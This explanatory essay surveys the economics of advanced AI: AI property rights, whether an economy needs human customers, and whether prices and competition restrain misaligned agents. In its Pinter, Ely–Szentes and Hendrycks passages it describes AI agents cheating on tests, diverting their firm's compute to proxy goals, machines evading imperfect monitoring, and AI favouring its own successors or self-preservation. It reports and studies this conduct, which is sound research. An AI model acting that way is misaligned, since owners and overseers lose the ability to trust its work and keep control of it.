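Keeping the peace wouldn't guarantee people a large share of the economy. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. But if the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, people could expect only 4% from a war, and the AIs 76%. A peaceful deal that left people with 5% would then be better for both sides than fighting.

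AIs could also come to own most of the economy without threatening anybody. Assadi said on AXRP that AIs would probably "control most of the property in the future" whatever people did, because they would earn higher wages than people and invest the money. He put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or slavery at roughly 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

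Taxes could slow the growth of an AI's wealth, but they would have to be very heavy to stop it if that wealth was growing fast. Salib and Goldstein warn that such taxes could make an AI's property rights almost meaningless. If AIs behave well because the law protects their wealth, a government that taxed them enough to keep most wealth in human hands might give them a reason to rebel.

Salib and Goldstein would rather restrict what AIs can do with their money. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence and require them to report how they use their computing power. Fines would work better than they do now, since AIs would have something to lose. But governments would have to enforce these rules against AIs that owned most of the economy, and many citizens might depend on those AIs for work.

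## Whether an economy needs human customers

Many people doubt that automation could go as far as these scenarios require, because firms that replaced all their workers would have nobody left to sell to. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that mass production must decline under full automation because the people who live on wages are also the people who buy the products. If Ford is right, the owners of automated firms, whether people or AIs, would have to keep the public reasonably well off to stay in business.

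The blogger cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, calls it a fallacy that an AI economy would need human customers. Lions would eat any food a firm gave them but would give very little in return, so feeding them is bad business. A firm wants customers because of what they pay. Suppose a bakery pays $100 in tax, the government gives the $100 to people without jobs, and they spend it on the bakery's bread. The bakery has its $100 back but no longer has the bread, so the arrangement hasn't made it richer, though there are other excellent reasons to feed people this way.

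An AI-run firm can sell its work to buy electricity, much as a person sells theirs to buy food. cousin_it suggests thinking of growth as the final product, with firms trading so that each can get more land and build more machines. A few people might direct some of these firms, but competition would make those firms behave like the rest. Everyone else would be like the small creatures that live around the player's factories in the video game *Factorio*. If one of them offered the factory owner twigs to leave the local water alone, the owner would refuse, because other firms would pay more for goods made with that water.

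Scott Alexander couldn't tell whether a whole economy could work like his steel and mining companies, which had no customers but each other.

### An economy with no people in it

The economist Anton Korinek's paper *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) shows that an economy could, at least in theory, function without human customers. Economists normally treat people as agents, who consume and work, and machines as objects, which people invest in and use. Korinek instead describes both as absorbing resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and as supplying work. An article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business quotes his summary: "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity".

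In his simplest example, a machine can do anything a person can, and output depends on work and on a fixed supply of something like land. With made-up numbers, suppose that

output = √(land × work).

There are 300 hectares of land. A person does 1 unit of work and needs 1 unit of output to live. A machine does 2 units of work and needs half a unit for power and repairs. People and machines multiply until they have just enough to keep their numbers steady. The result depends on who owns the land:

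| Situation | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no machines | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| People own all the land | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| Machines own all the land | 0 | 2,400 | 1,200 |

When people own the land, machines are good for them, because the same land supports 100 more people. But wages provide only 100 of the 400 units that people need, and rent provides the other 300. Work provides each person with only a quarter of what they need, so anybody without land would starve, even though the economy produces twice as much as before.

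When machines own the land, they produce 1,200 units and use all of them, so nothing goes unsold. The economy can continue indefinitely. Output is higher than in either economy with people, so GDP would be a very bad guide to how people were doing.

The demonstration shows that an economy without human customers is possible, but not that ours is becoming one. It assumes that machines can build and repair each other without human help and, like the economist Thomas Malthus, that populations grow until everyone is barely surviving. Human populations mostly stopped growing this way as they got richer. The assumption fits machines better, since firms have a reason to keep building them as long as each additional machine earns more than it costs.

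Machines would also have to acquire the land. A second presentation, Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), lists several ways they could do this, including being more productive, saving more patiently, outwitting people, and using force. A human owner who spent everything on more machines would have nearly the same effect as a machine owner.

Korinek also works out what happens if machines keep getting more productive without limit. People's wages and numbers fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

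- People keep all the land and other scarce resources, so machines get only their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into the things people consume.
- Machines need something that only human work can provide.

Salib and Goldstein, as well as Assadi, propose giving AIs property rights, which conflicts with keeping all scarce resources in human hands. In Korinek's model, those rights would let machines compete with people for land.

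### Wheat or computing

One hectare of land shows how people could lose that competition. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the hectare grows 5 tonnes of wheat a year, which sell for $300 a tonne. Seed, fuel and labour cost $1,000, so a farmer can pay at most $500 a year in rent. A computing firm could cover the hectare with solar panels, run its chips on the electricity and have $5,000 a year left after all its other costs. The firm could therefore pay up to ten times as much rent as the farmer. The farmer could match that only if wheat rose to $1,200 a tonne.

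One data centre wouldn't have this effect, because a few hectares make no difference to the world price of wheat. The price would quadruple only if computing firms were bidding for nearly all the land.

Two hypothetical households each spend $5,000 a year on food. One owns 20 hectares, and the other owns no land and earns $40,000 from a job. If food prices rise in line with wheat, each food bill rises to $20,000. The landowner's rental income rises from $10,000 to $100,000, leaving that household $75,000 better off. The wage earner is $15,000 worse off, even though nobody has robbed them and wheat is no harder to grow than before. If AI also pushed the wage down to $18,000, the wage earner would go hungry.

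This is why Korinek thinks the danger comes from scarce resources that nobody can make more of, such as land. He suggests giving people a regular income, reserving some resources for them, or steering technology in a safer direction. A law could reserve farmland for farming, for example. If technology let computing firms get all their power from deserts, they would have no reason to bid for wheat fields.

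### Why a slump might come first

These examples describe an economy that has had time to adjust. A furniture factory can eventually switch to making servers, but not in the month its customers lose their jobs. Furniture sales, shops and mortgage payments all depend on wages today, so losing human customers could do a lot of damage in the short run even if the economy could manage without them later.

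Imas illustrates this with a story about an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the workers pick coconuts and may be better off, because fish is cheaper. When machines pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the machines produce 200 items a day, though they could produce 10,000.

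He then puts numbers on the idea. In the short run, output in his model depends on how much people spend:

output = spending that doesn't depend on income ÷ (1 − share of income that people spend).

At first, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90% of it, while owners receive 40% and spend 20% of it. Together they spend 62% of income. Other spending, which doesn't depend on income, is 38, so output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. Then AI cuts the workers' share to 5%, and the two groups together spend only 23.5% of income. Cheaper goods raise the other spending slightly, from 38 to 40. Output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

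This version leaves out investment. Money that owners don't spend on themselves could pay for new factories, and falling interest rates would encourage this. Imas calculates that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at 100. If interest rates couldn't fall far enough, output would end up at about 37.

He thinks such a collapse is unlikely. The owners would need to have everything they wanted and see nothing worth building during the greatest technological boom in history. Governments would also probably act before then.

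Imas also discusses *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation hurts the economy by reducing workers' savings. Young people's savings pay for machinery, so when software lowers their wages, there is less machinery. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. The fall doesn't happen if people save a much larger share of their wages. Owners or AIs that reinvest their profits might also replace the lost savings.

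### The Citrini scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini Research, 2026) brought fear of a collapse in spending to Wall Street that February. Citrini, an investment research firm, wrote it as a memo dated June 2028 and called it a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, firms replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and the firms that sell to them protect their profits by buying more AI and laying off more people. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak.

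Falling sales don't slow the purchase of AI in this story, because AI saves money. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total spending has fallen by $15 million. The damage is large because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, according to Citrini Research. One product manager goes from a salary of $180,000 to driving for Uber for $45,000, and competition from people like her lowers other drivers' pay.

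Stocks fell that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay was partly responsible. Frank Flight (2026), responding for the trading firm Citadel Securities in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. This showed that the spiral hadn't started, but it didn't rule out a later one. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Flight also argued that automating so much work so quickly would drive up the price of computing until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks.

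Flight's best argument is that owners still spend their profits, invest them or pay them in tax. Apart from unsold stock, GDP consists of things that somebody bought, so if GDP is high there must be buyers, even if they aren't households. This also applies to what Citrini Research calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never reaches ordinary households.

If Flight is right, the economy as a whole can survive, but the people who lost their jobs may still suffer. If owners put their profits into data centres, demand holds up without the former office workers, which is almost exactly what cousin_it predicts. Lichtenberg describes a milder precedent, the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when Britain's output per person grew but wages stagnated. The economy didn't collapse for lack of customers, but workers waited a long time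 to share in the growth.

### A firm that gains by producing less

A firm could even make more money by eliminating its customers' wages and shrinking the economy. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy in which one firm is the only seller and the only employer. Workers own no shares, and the number of machines is fixed. The firm can run its machines with workers or use AI to run them without workers.

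In round numbers, the firm starts by producing 100 units and paying 45 of them in wages, which leaves 55. As AI improves, nothing changes until the machines can produce about 60 units on their own. The firm then dismisses everyone. Output falls by about 40%, more than American GDP fell in the Great Depression, but the firm keeps all 60 units, 5 more than before. AI would then have to become about two-thirds more productive for output to return to 100.

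The workers can't find other jobs because there is no other employer. In a competitive economy, another employer could hire them cheaply and use them to produce more. Barkan acknowledges that real markets lie somewhere between perfect competition and none, and that output falls for only some choices of numbers. More machines would also help, but the model doesn't include building them. Still, the model shows a mistake in the argument that firms would ruin themselves by impoverishing the public. The workers in the model were customers only because the firm paid them, and once AI was good enough, the firm was paying them more than their work added.

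### Who is buying now

The largest technology companies already spend heavily on things that households don't buy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported in October that five of them would spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. In February, Flight had put AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of American GDP. At that ratio, $828 billion would be about 2.5%. Household spending is about 70% of GDP.

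This money creates demand for chips, turbines and concrete long before anyone knows how many people will pay for the AI, but the firms spending it are still counting on future customers. Fears about the spending helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, by $1 trillion, which suggests that shareholders want to know who those customers will be. Many will be other businesses, but a bank that uses AI to process mortgages still needs people who want houses. The spending shows that firms can be very large buyers, but not that they could keep buying if households stopped.

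An economy might not need human customers if enough owners wanted growth for its own sake. In a June 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend, but prefers to let it build data centres. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, said such people could matter more over time, because someone who never tires of owning more machines will save more than someone who does, and will eventually hold most of the wealth. The economy will then mostly make what that person wants. The same would be true of an AI that saved more than people did.

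### Services that people want from people

People would remain important customers for much longer if they could keep earning. Imas argued in the same interview that they might, because some services are worth more when a person provides them. His argument covers doctors as well as ballet dancers. Even if AI did all of a doctor's paperwork and most of the diagnosis, patients might still pay extra for a human to tell them the result and comfort them.

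Imas and his colleagues tested this with an art print. They told some people that a person had made it and others that an AI had, then measured how much real money each group would pay. When there was one copy, people valued the human-made print much more than the AI print. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist, which they no longer felt when hundreds of others had the same print. The result supports his view of doctors, who see one patient at a time, but is less encouraging for people who make things in large numbers.

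Human services could become a larger part of the economy as machines improve. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, but according to Patel, the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen because the price fell even faster. If people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted, they might spend most of their money on services from other people.

Trammell expects the opposite, though he says it could go either way. He imagines a Mongolian economist in the distant past predicting the effects of automation. This economist might expect people to get all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

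Patel raised another problem, which is that only people want human baristas. When people buy machine-made goods, their money leaves the human part of the economy, and machines don't spend it on coffee. The effect is easy to calculate:

people's total income = income from outside ÷ (1 − share they spend on each other).

Income from outside means rent, dividends and government payments. Suppose people receive $100 this way and spend half of everything they get on each other's services. Their total income is $200, of which $100 is wages. If they spend 90% on each other's services, their total income is $1,000. But if they receive nothing from outside, they can still cut each other's hair but can't buy anything from the machines, such as wheat grown on land they don't own. Human services can multiply an income that people already have, so the result still depends on who owns the land and capital.

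### What the missing data would show

"We don't have any data," Imas told Patel, and he called for a Manhattan Project to collect some. Researchers could offer people two versions of a service, one fully automated and one in which a person does a single task, and measure how much more they pay for the version with a person. They would have to repeat the test for many years, because someone who dislikes an AI therapist in 2026 may prefer one in 2036. If customers kept paying extra for human involvement in many kinds of work, people could keep earning and spending wages long after machines could do their jobs.

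Supply-chain data would show whether a machine-only economy was getting closer. People still mine the metal and build the robots that an automated factory uses. Trammell noted that capital receives about half of the income across the whole supply chain for American computers and electronics, and that this share has been very stable. If capital's share of some product rose to nearly 100%, machines would be making that product from start to finish. Korinek's economy would need this to happen for everything that machines use, including chips and power stations.

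In 2026, firms were apparently finding new uses for computing faster than manufacturers could add capacity. Patel observed that renting an H100, a chip that companies use to run AI, cost more that year than three years earlier, although much better chips had since come out. If demand for computing keeps outpacing supply while household spending stagnates, the hope that automated firms will need human customers will look much weaker.

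## Whether prices and competition restrain a misaligned AI

Even an AI that didn't need human customers would give something up by misusing its firm's resources, because computing time spent on its own project can't be used for work that earns money. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether this loss is enough to deter such an AI. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, but the November paper gives Pinter's own views, not the bank's.

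### An agent with two aims

Each firm in Pinter's model has a fixed amount of computing capacity, A, and lets an AI agent decide how to use it. The agent diverts b of this capacity to a task its owner did not authorise and uses the remaining A − b for useful work. For example, a coding agent might use part of its capacity to pass performance tests without writing the software the firm needs. The owner knows the agent tends to do this but can't prevent it. After the agent chooses b, the owner hires workers to turn the useful work into products.

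The agent chooses b to make this total as large as possible:

m(X) × Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Π(A − b) is the profit the firm makes from useful work at current wages and prices. The agent multiplies this profit by m(X), the share of their income that people can expect to keep when all agents in the economy divert a total of X. The rest of the formula is the agent's proxy score, where ψ is the weight the agent gives the score and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion becomes less rewarding.

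People may not keep all their income because diversion can do damage outside the firm, for instance by disrupting systems that many firms share. Pinter assumes that a common disaster happens with probability

q(X) = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. After a disaster, people keep only a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − q + ρq. Each agent is too small to affect wages, prices or the risk of disaster by itself.

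The agent stops diverting when one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it would add to the score. If Πₐ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity, this happens when

m(X) × Πₐ = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b).

If ψ is small enough, even the first unit isn't worth diverting, so an agent can have a misaligned goal and never act on it.

### How prices push back

Pinter illustrates the model with made-up numbers. Each firm has 1 unit of capacity, output is (1 − b)^0.2, and workers receive 40% of it. If no agent diverts anything, extra useful capacity adds profit at a rate of 0.20 per unit. If every agent diverts half its capacity, this rate rises to 0.35, so each agent has a stronger reason to go back to useful work.

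Useful capacity becomes more valuable partly because each firm has less of it, which would raise the rate to 0.32 even if wages stayed the same. Firms with less useful AI work also want fewer workers, so wages fall by 13%, which makes the remaining AI work more profitable. This is price discipline, and in this example it adds only about 0.03 to the agent's incentive, while workers bear the cost through lower wages.

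Pinter also sets b₀ at 0.1 and ψ at 0.023. With these values and no risk of a common disaster, the agents would divert only 1.4% of their capacity.

### How shared risk can undo the restraint

A likely disaster makes useful work less attractive, because the firm may lose the profit. But it doesn't change the agent's score. For example, a coding agent still gets credit for passing a test today even if the company collapses next month. As agents divert more, a disaster becomes more likely and each agent gains less by doing its job.

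In Pinter's example, ξ is 5 and ρ is 0.01, so a disaster destroys 99% of people's income. Putting different levels of diversion into the equations gives these incentives:

| If all agents divert | Expected profit from one more useful unit | Score from one more diverted unit | Agents then want to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.176 | 0.176 | stay there |
| 20% | 0.089 | 0.077 | divert less |
| 35% | 0.051 | 0.051 | stay there |
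| 50% | 0.032 | 0.038 | divert more |
| 87% | 0.024 | 0.024 | stay there |
| 95% | 0.041 | 0.022 | divert less |

The same economy, with the same agents, can therefore settle at 3% or 87% diversion. At 3%, the chance of disaster is 14% and output is almost normal. At 87%, disaster is nearly certain, and output is a third lower even before it happens. The balance at 35% is a tipping point. If agents expect the diversion they have just seen to continue, diversion slightly above 35% rises towards 87%, and diversion slightly below 35% falls back to 3%.

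A small change in the agents' goals could also remove the good outcome. If ψ rose by 18%, from 0.023 to just over 0.027, only the high-diversion outcome would remain. Lowering ψ slightly afterwards might not help, because the high-diversion outcome exists for any ψ above about 0.017.

These numbers describe an extreme disaster that destroys 99% of people's income. If it destroyed half, the equations would have only one solution, with diversion of about 2%. The bad outcome also requires the disaster to reduce the agents' scores by a smaller proportion than profits. If it reduced both by the same proportion, it would no longer encourage diversion. An agent whose private project needed a working power grid would have its own reason to avoid a disaster.

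Price discipline also works only on agents that want their firms to make money. If an agent cared only about its own project, higher profits from useful work wouldn't bring it back to that work. The model is therefore a better guide to an agent that cheats on tests than to one like Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, which earns money only until it no longer needs it.

### Too much AI, or too little

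Pinter then lets owners decide how much capacity to install. Each owner takes wages and the risk of disaster as given. But if they all expand, wages rise, which weakens price discipline. The agents also divert part of the new capacity, which makes a disaster more likely. In one example, owners install 1 unit each, although people would be best off with 0.86.

With two industries, the opposite can happen. Suppose one industry makes software and the other makes devices that need it. The software agents divert 61% of their capacity, while the device agents divert almost nothing. More AI capacity in the device industry means more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. This gives the software agents a reason to do more useful work, so total diversion falls and people are better off.

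In that example, a tax on AI capacity would help people if applied to the software industry but hurt them if applied to the device industry. Pinter tried 27 versions with different values of ψ, and expanding the device industry helped in 25. The effect disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. To use such a tax, a government would need to know which industries' agents were misbehaving, and by how much.

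Owners can also pay to check their agents' work, for instance with hidden tests, which lowers ψ. Catalini and colleagues worry that firms will check too little because other people bear some of the damage. Pinter finds an opposing effect. When every firm checks more, useful output grows and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and diversion a little more tempting again. Firms would therefore spend slightly too much on checking if there were no shared risk, but with shared risk they might spend too much or too little. But if firms moved a small part of their budgets from new AI capacity to checking, people would gain, because the agents would divert less and useful output wouldn't fall.

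### One controller for many firms

Many firms might rent their agents from the same provider, and a single AI might direct them all. Such a controller would take into account that diverting capacity lowers the wages all its clients pay. Lower wages offset part of the clients' lost profit, so diversion costs the controller less than it costs a small agent. With Pinter's numbers and no shared risk, one controller for the entire economy would divert about 8% of capacity, compared with 1.4% for independent agents.

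A single controller of all the firms would also take into account its effect on the risk of disaster. A small agent ignores this risk because its own contribution is negligible, but the controller would be risking all its clients' profits. Given the disaster in Pinter's example, it would divert nothing. Concentrated control could therefore be safer than competition among many agents, as long as the controller still wants its clients to do well.

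### Asking AI models for the numbers

To find more realistic numbers, Pinter asked four AI models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each model answered three times, estimating how strongly the firms' agents would favour the proxy score, how likely a common disaster would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income people would keep afterwards.

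With the models' central estimates, the equations always have a single solution. Agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, and the chance of disaster in the year is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Shared risk adds little to diversion, at most about 0.13 percentage points.

The low level of diversion comes mostly from the AI models' answers, not from the economics, since most of the answers included a direct estimate of how much the agents would divert without shared risk. The answers also differed on what counted as diversion, with some referring to cheating on tests inside a firm and others to interference with shared systems. Because AI models were estimating how badly AI systems behave, any tendency to underestimate bad behavior by AI would affect all twelve answers.

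The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chances of disaster were 68% and 83%. Pinter could produce several equilibria by combining values from one model's ranges, though no model proposed that combination. The exercise shows which numbers matter, but they still need to be measured.

### Machines that copy themselves

Pinter's agents react to prices, but their goals are fixed. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies which goals survive when machines build other machines, using a model in which no agent tries to cheat anyone.

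The model economy has machines, a fixed supply of electricity, and goods for people. Each machine lasts one round of production. Its software contains a number, h, and the machine turns its first h units of output into copies of itself and the rest into goods. The best machine for people has h = 1, because it replaces itself once and turns the rest of its output into goods. A copying error might create a mutant with h = 1.1, so that ten mutants leave eleven copies. People still decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug any of them.

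If buyers can see each machine's software, prices solve the problem. Nobody pays for mutants, so a firm that owns one can't sell the extra copies. The firm then has no reason to give it much electricity, so the mutants die out.

If buyers can't tell machines apart, all machines sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The ratio of mutants with h = 1.1 to the other machines then grows by 10% every round, so after 100 rounds it is nearly 14,000 times larger. In the only stable outcome, machines use all the electricity to make more machines, and people get nothing.

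Ely and Szentes find that monitoring doesn't help unless it is perfect. Suppose buyers see how many copies a machine made, with an error of at most 0.1 either way, and that errors near the limit are rare. An honest machine never shows a reading above 1.1, so people scrap every machine that does, along with its copies. If errors follow a triangular distribution, a mutant that makes h = 1.05 copies is caught 12.5% of the time. It leaves 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, surviving copies on average, so it dies out. But a mutant with h = 1.01 is caught only 0.5% of the time, so it leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and spreads.

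This mutation spreads very slowly, though. If it started in one machine in a million, it would need about 2,800 rounds to reach half of them. With monitoring ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading mutant would need about 280,000 rounds. If machines copied themselves once a day, the first spread would take about eight years and the second more than seven centuries. Better monitoring therefore gives people much more time, but it can't make the economy permanently stable.

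The result also depends on the pattern of errors. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the mutant with h = 1.01 could be identified 5% of the time, and scrapping suspicious machines would eliminate it. Oddly, electricity is free in the final outcome because nobody can make money with it, so people would lose nothing by cutting off the machines' power. They don't do so because the model contains only buyers and sellers, and nobody who could decide for everyone.

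### Changing behaviour or changing the population

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, describes Ely and Szentes's result as a stark failure of the theorem that competitive markets are efficient. The result is consistent with Pinter's finding that prices restrain agents, because prices have different effects in the two models. They change what an agent does in Pinter's model, but in Ely and Szentes's, a machine ignores prices, which can only determine how many machines of each kind there are.

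For competition to restrain a misaligned AI, buyers have to know what they are buying. Well-informed buyers select among AI systems much as breeders select dogs, and breeding has made many animals gentler. If nobody can tell the systems apart, selection is more like evolution in the wild. The researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. *The Selfish Machine* replies that this argument is not compelling as it stands.

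AI systems also replicate differently from Ely and Szentes's machines. A company that runs a million copies of an AI makes them all from one stored file, so it can easily catch copying errors by checking that the copies are identical. Ely and Szentes's model fits better where AI helps train the next AI, because nobody can compare the new system with a perfect original. An AI that slightly favoured successors like itself might then have an advantage, even without a plan.

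Both processes could happen at once. Agents might cheat less when useful work pays well, while firms keep replacing them with whichever agents appear to perform best. If good performance were easy to fake, the replacements would be better at passing tests, and ψ would rise with each generation. Pinter's assumption of a fixed goal would then be reasonable over a year but not over a decade.

### Whether one company could supply all the AI

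Competition can't restrain an AI that has no competitors. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or close to it. They also warn that machine learning looks like a natural monopoly, because training a model is very expensive while answering one more question costs almost nothing.

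Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, each answer costs a tenth of a cent to produce, and people ask a trillion questions. One company can answer them all for $2 billion. Two companies that each train a model and answer half the questions spend $3 billion in total. If they compete until the price of an answer falls to a tenth of a cent, neither recovers its training costs, and eventually one may leave the market. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* describes the industry in much this way: companies are in a fierce price war now, but growing training costs push the industry towards concentration. A company with a popular model might also collect more data from its users, improve the model faster and attract even more users.

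Goldstein and Salib (2026), the philosopher and law professor who want to give AIs property rights, disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They argue that a second company can afford to enter the market because training costs, though large in dollars, are small compared with the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost OpenAI about $1 billion, while the company expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

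Training a model slightly behind the best one is also much cheaper than training the best one. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train and was the best model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a considerably better model that cost just over $5 million to train, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years, so nobody could charge monopoly prices for it for long.

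They also doubt that user data still gives the leader a big advantage. Since late 2024, companies have improved their models largely by letting them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a rival can build such problems without any users. In 2017, Google had the money, the computers and the invention that today's language models depend on, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

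This is strong evidence about the market for chatbots and general office work, where many customers will accept a model that is six months old. It is weaker evidence about activities in which the best competitor takes nearly all the profit, such as trading shares. The leading developer might also keep its best model for itself and use it to develop the next one faster than others could follow. If progress were very rapid, a six-month lead could mean a large gap in capability.

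Goldstein and Salib discuss only the models, not chips, cloud computing or electricity. A $1 billion training run looks cheap next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest technology companies are spending on infrastructure. If few companies can afford data centres on that scale, those companies could have market power over everyone who needs to run a model, however many models there are.

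### Whether one firm could run everything

A company could sell most of the world's AI without controlling the firms that use it. To capture most markets, an AI would need to run businesses in many industries. Human companies have always found that difficult because large firms are hard to coordinate, managers can't explain everything they know, and employees may work less hard when nobody is watching. Hadfield and Koh point out that these limits come from human nature and might not apply to AI. One copy of an agent can pass everything it has learned to the others, and designers may be able to stop agents from slacking.

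A company could grow much larger if AI made its divisions cheaper to coordinate. Suppose that each division earns $10 million a year and that keeping any two divisions coordinated costs $1 million. An eleventh division would have to be coordinated with the other ten, which would cost the full $10 million it brings in, so the company stops growing at about ten. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000 per pair, the company can profitably grow to about 1,000 divisions. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few giants that operate in almost every industry.

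But AI could make it easier for separate firms to work together. A small firm's agent could find suppliers, compare offers and negotiate contracts in seconds, which would remove some of the reasons to be part of a large company. Whether firms grow therefore depends on whether AI reduces the cost of managing people and machines faster than the cost of doing business with other firms.

### Agents on the buyer's side

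AI could also make customers much harder to exploit. *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (Page, 2026) describes a journalist who subscribed to the *New York Times* online but had to telephone to cancel. He never called, and the payments stopped only when somebody stole his credit card. Customers also rarely read contracts. Among 48,154 visitors to 90 software companies' websites, at most 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for a second or more.

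Small obstacles like these can give a firm a surprising amount of market power. Suppose every shop sells a kettle for $20, and going to another shop takes $1 worth of a customer's time and effort. A shop can charge $20.90, because a customer who is already there won't leave to save 90 cents. Once all the shops have done this, each can add another 90 cents. The economist Peter Diamond showed that under some conditions prices can keep rising until they reach the level a monopolist would charge, even with many shops. An AI agent that could check every shop's price with almost no effort would stop these increases.

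Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, compares companies to an early form of superintelligence because they can put far more thought into a sale than a customer can. He says in Cowen (2026), *The economics of agents*, that he expects personal agents to narrow this gap. If everyone's agent spent the equivalent of ten hours researching each purchase, companies would gain more by improving their products and less by confusing people. A new firm with a better product could also win customers without being famous, which would make it harder for one AI-run firm to hold on to a market.

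Collison isn't sure whether this would spread sales among more firms. Agents might discover that people have very different tastes, or they might all recommend the same product. He also assumes that the agents would act in the customer's interest, but a company that supplied agents to both shoppers and shops could make money by steering the shoppers. Sellers will have agents too, and Cowen expects some of them to raise prices together, whether or not their owners intend it.

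Even unintentional mistakes could be a problem if all the agents made the same ones. If a million agents each misjudge a product's value by around 10%, some too high and some too low, the average error is about 0.01%. But if they are all copies of one model that overrates a particular shop by 10%, the average error stays at 10%. Hadfield and Koh warn that prices would then stop reflecting what people want. They also describe research in which an agent's bias helps its owner. An agent that refuses to pay more than $60 for something worth $100 to its owner will miss some purchases, but it may force the seller to lower the price.

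Buyers' agents can bargain only with the money buyers have. They would help a customer with $1,000 get more for it, and a dominant firm that wanted the $1,000 would have to treat that customer well. They would do little for people who had lost their incomes, or against firms that sold mainly to other machines.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether prices restrain an agent by giving it a choice between useful work and an easy way to cheat, varying how much the useful work earns, and measuring how often it cheats. If it cheated less when useful work paid better, prices would restrain it at least somewhat. If pay made no difference, the reassuring force Pinter describes would not act on that agent. Researchers could also tell some agents that widespread cheating might ruin the firm, but only after the agents had received their scores, and see whether this made them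 more or less careful.

Ely and Szentes's result depends on what buyers can detect. Researchers could test this by mixing a few AI systems that slightly favour their own successors with ordinary ones, without telling companies which are which, and letting the companies choose using their usual tests. If companies rejected the biased systems, or at least replaced them soon afterwards, selection would be working in people's favour. If the biased systems gained customers, better prices wouldn't solve the problem, because buyers wouldn't know which systems to pay less for.

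The most useful measures of the market in AI models are how far cheap models lag behind the best ones and how much the leading company can charge. If the lag grew from months to years, and the leading company could raise its prices without losing customers, Goldstein and Salib would be wrong. Governments would also need to know how many firms leave their decisions to the same model. Ordinary business statistics wouldn't show this, because they would count a thousand companies that all rent one agent as separate companies.

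## What AI agents have done when given a business to run

Pinter had to ask AI models to guess how AI agents would treat a firm's resources. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests this more directly by giving agents a small business to run and recording what they do. Most of these businesses are simulated vending machines, but a few have been real shops.

### A year with a vending machine

Andon's main test, Vending-Bench 2, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a simulated year. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. According to Epoch AI's summary, *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers try to cheat the agent, some deliveries arrive late or never, and customers ask for refunds. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Much of the difficulty comes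 from this length, because an agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view and has to rely on notes and summaries for the rest.

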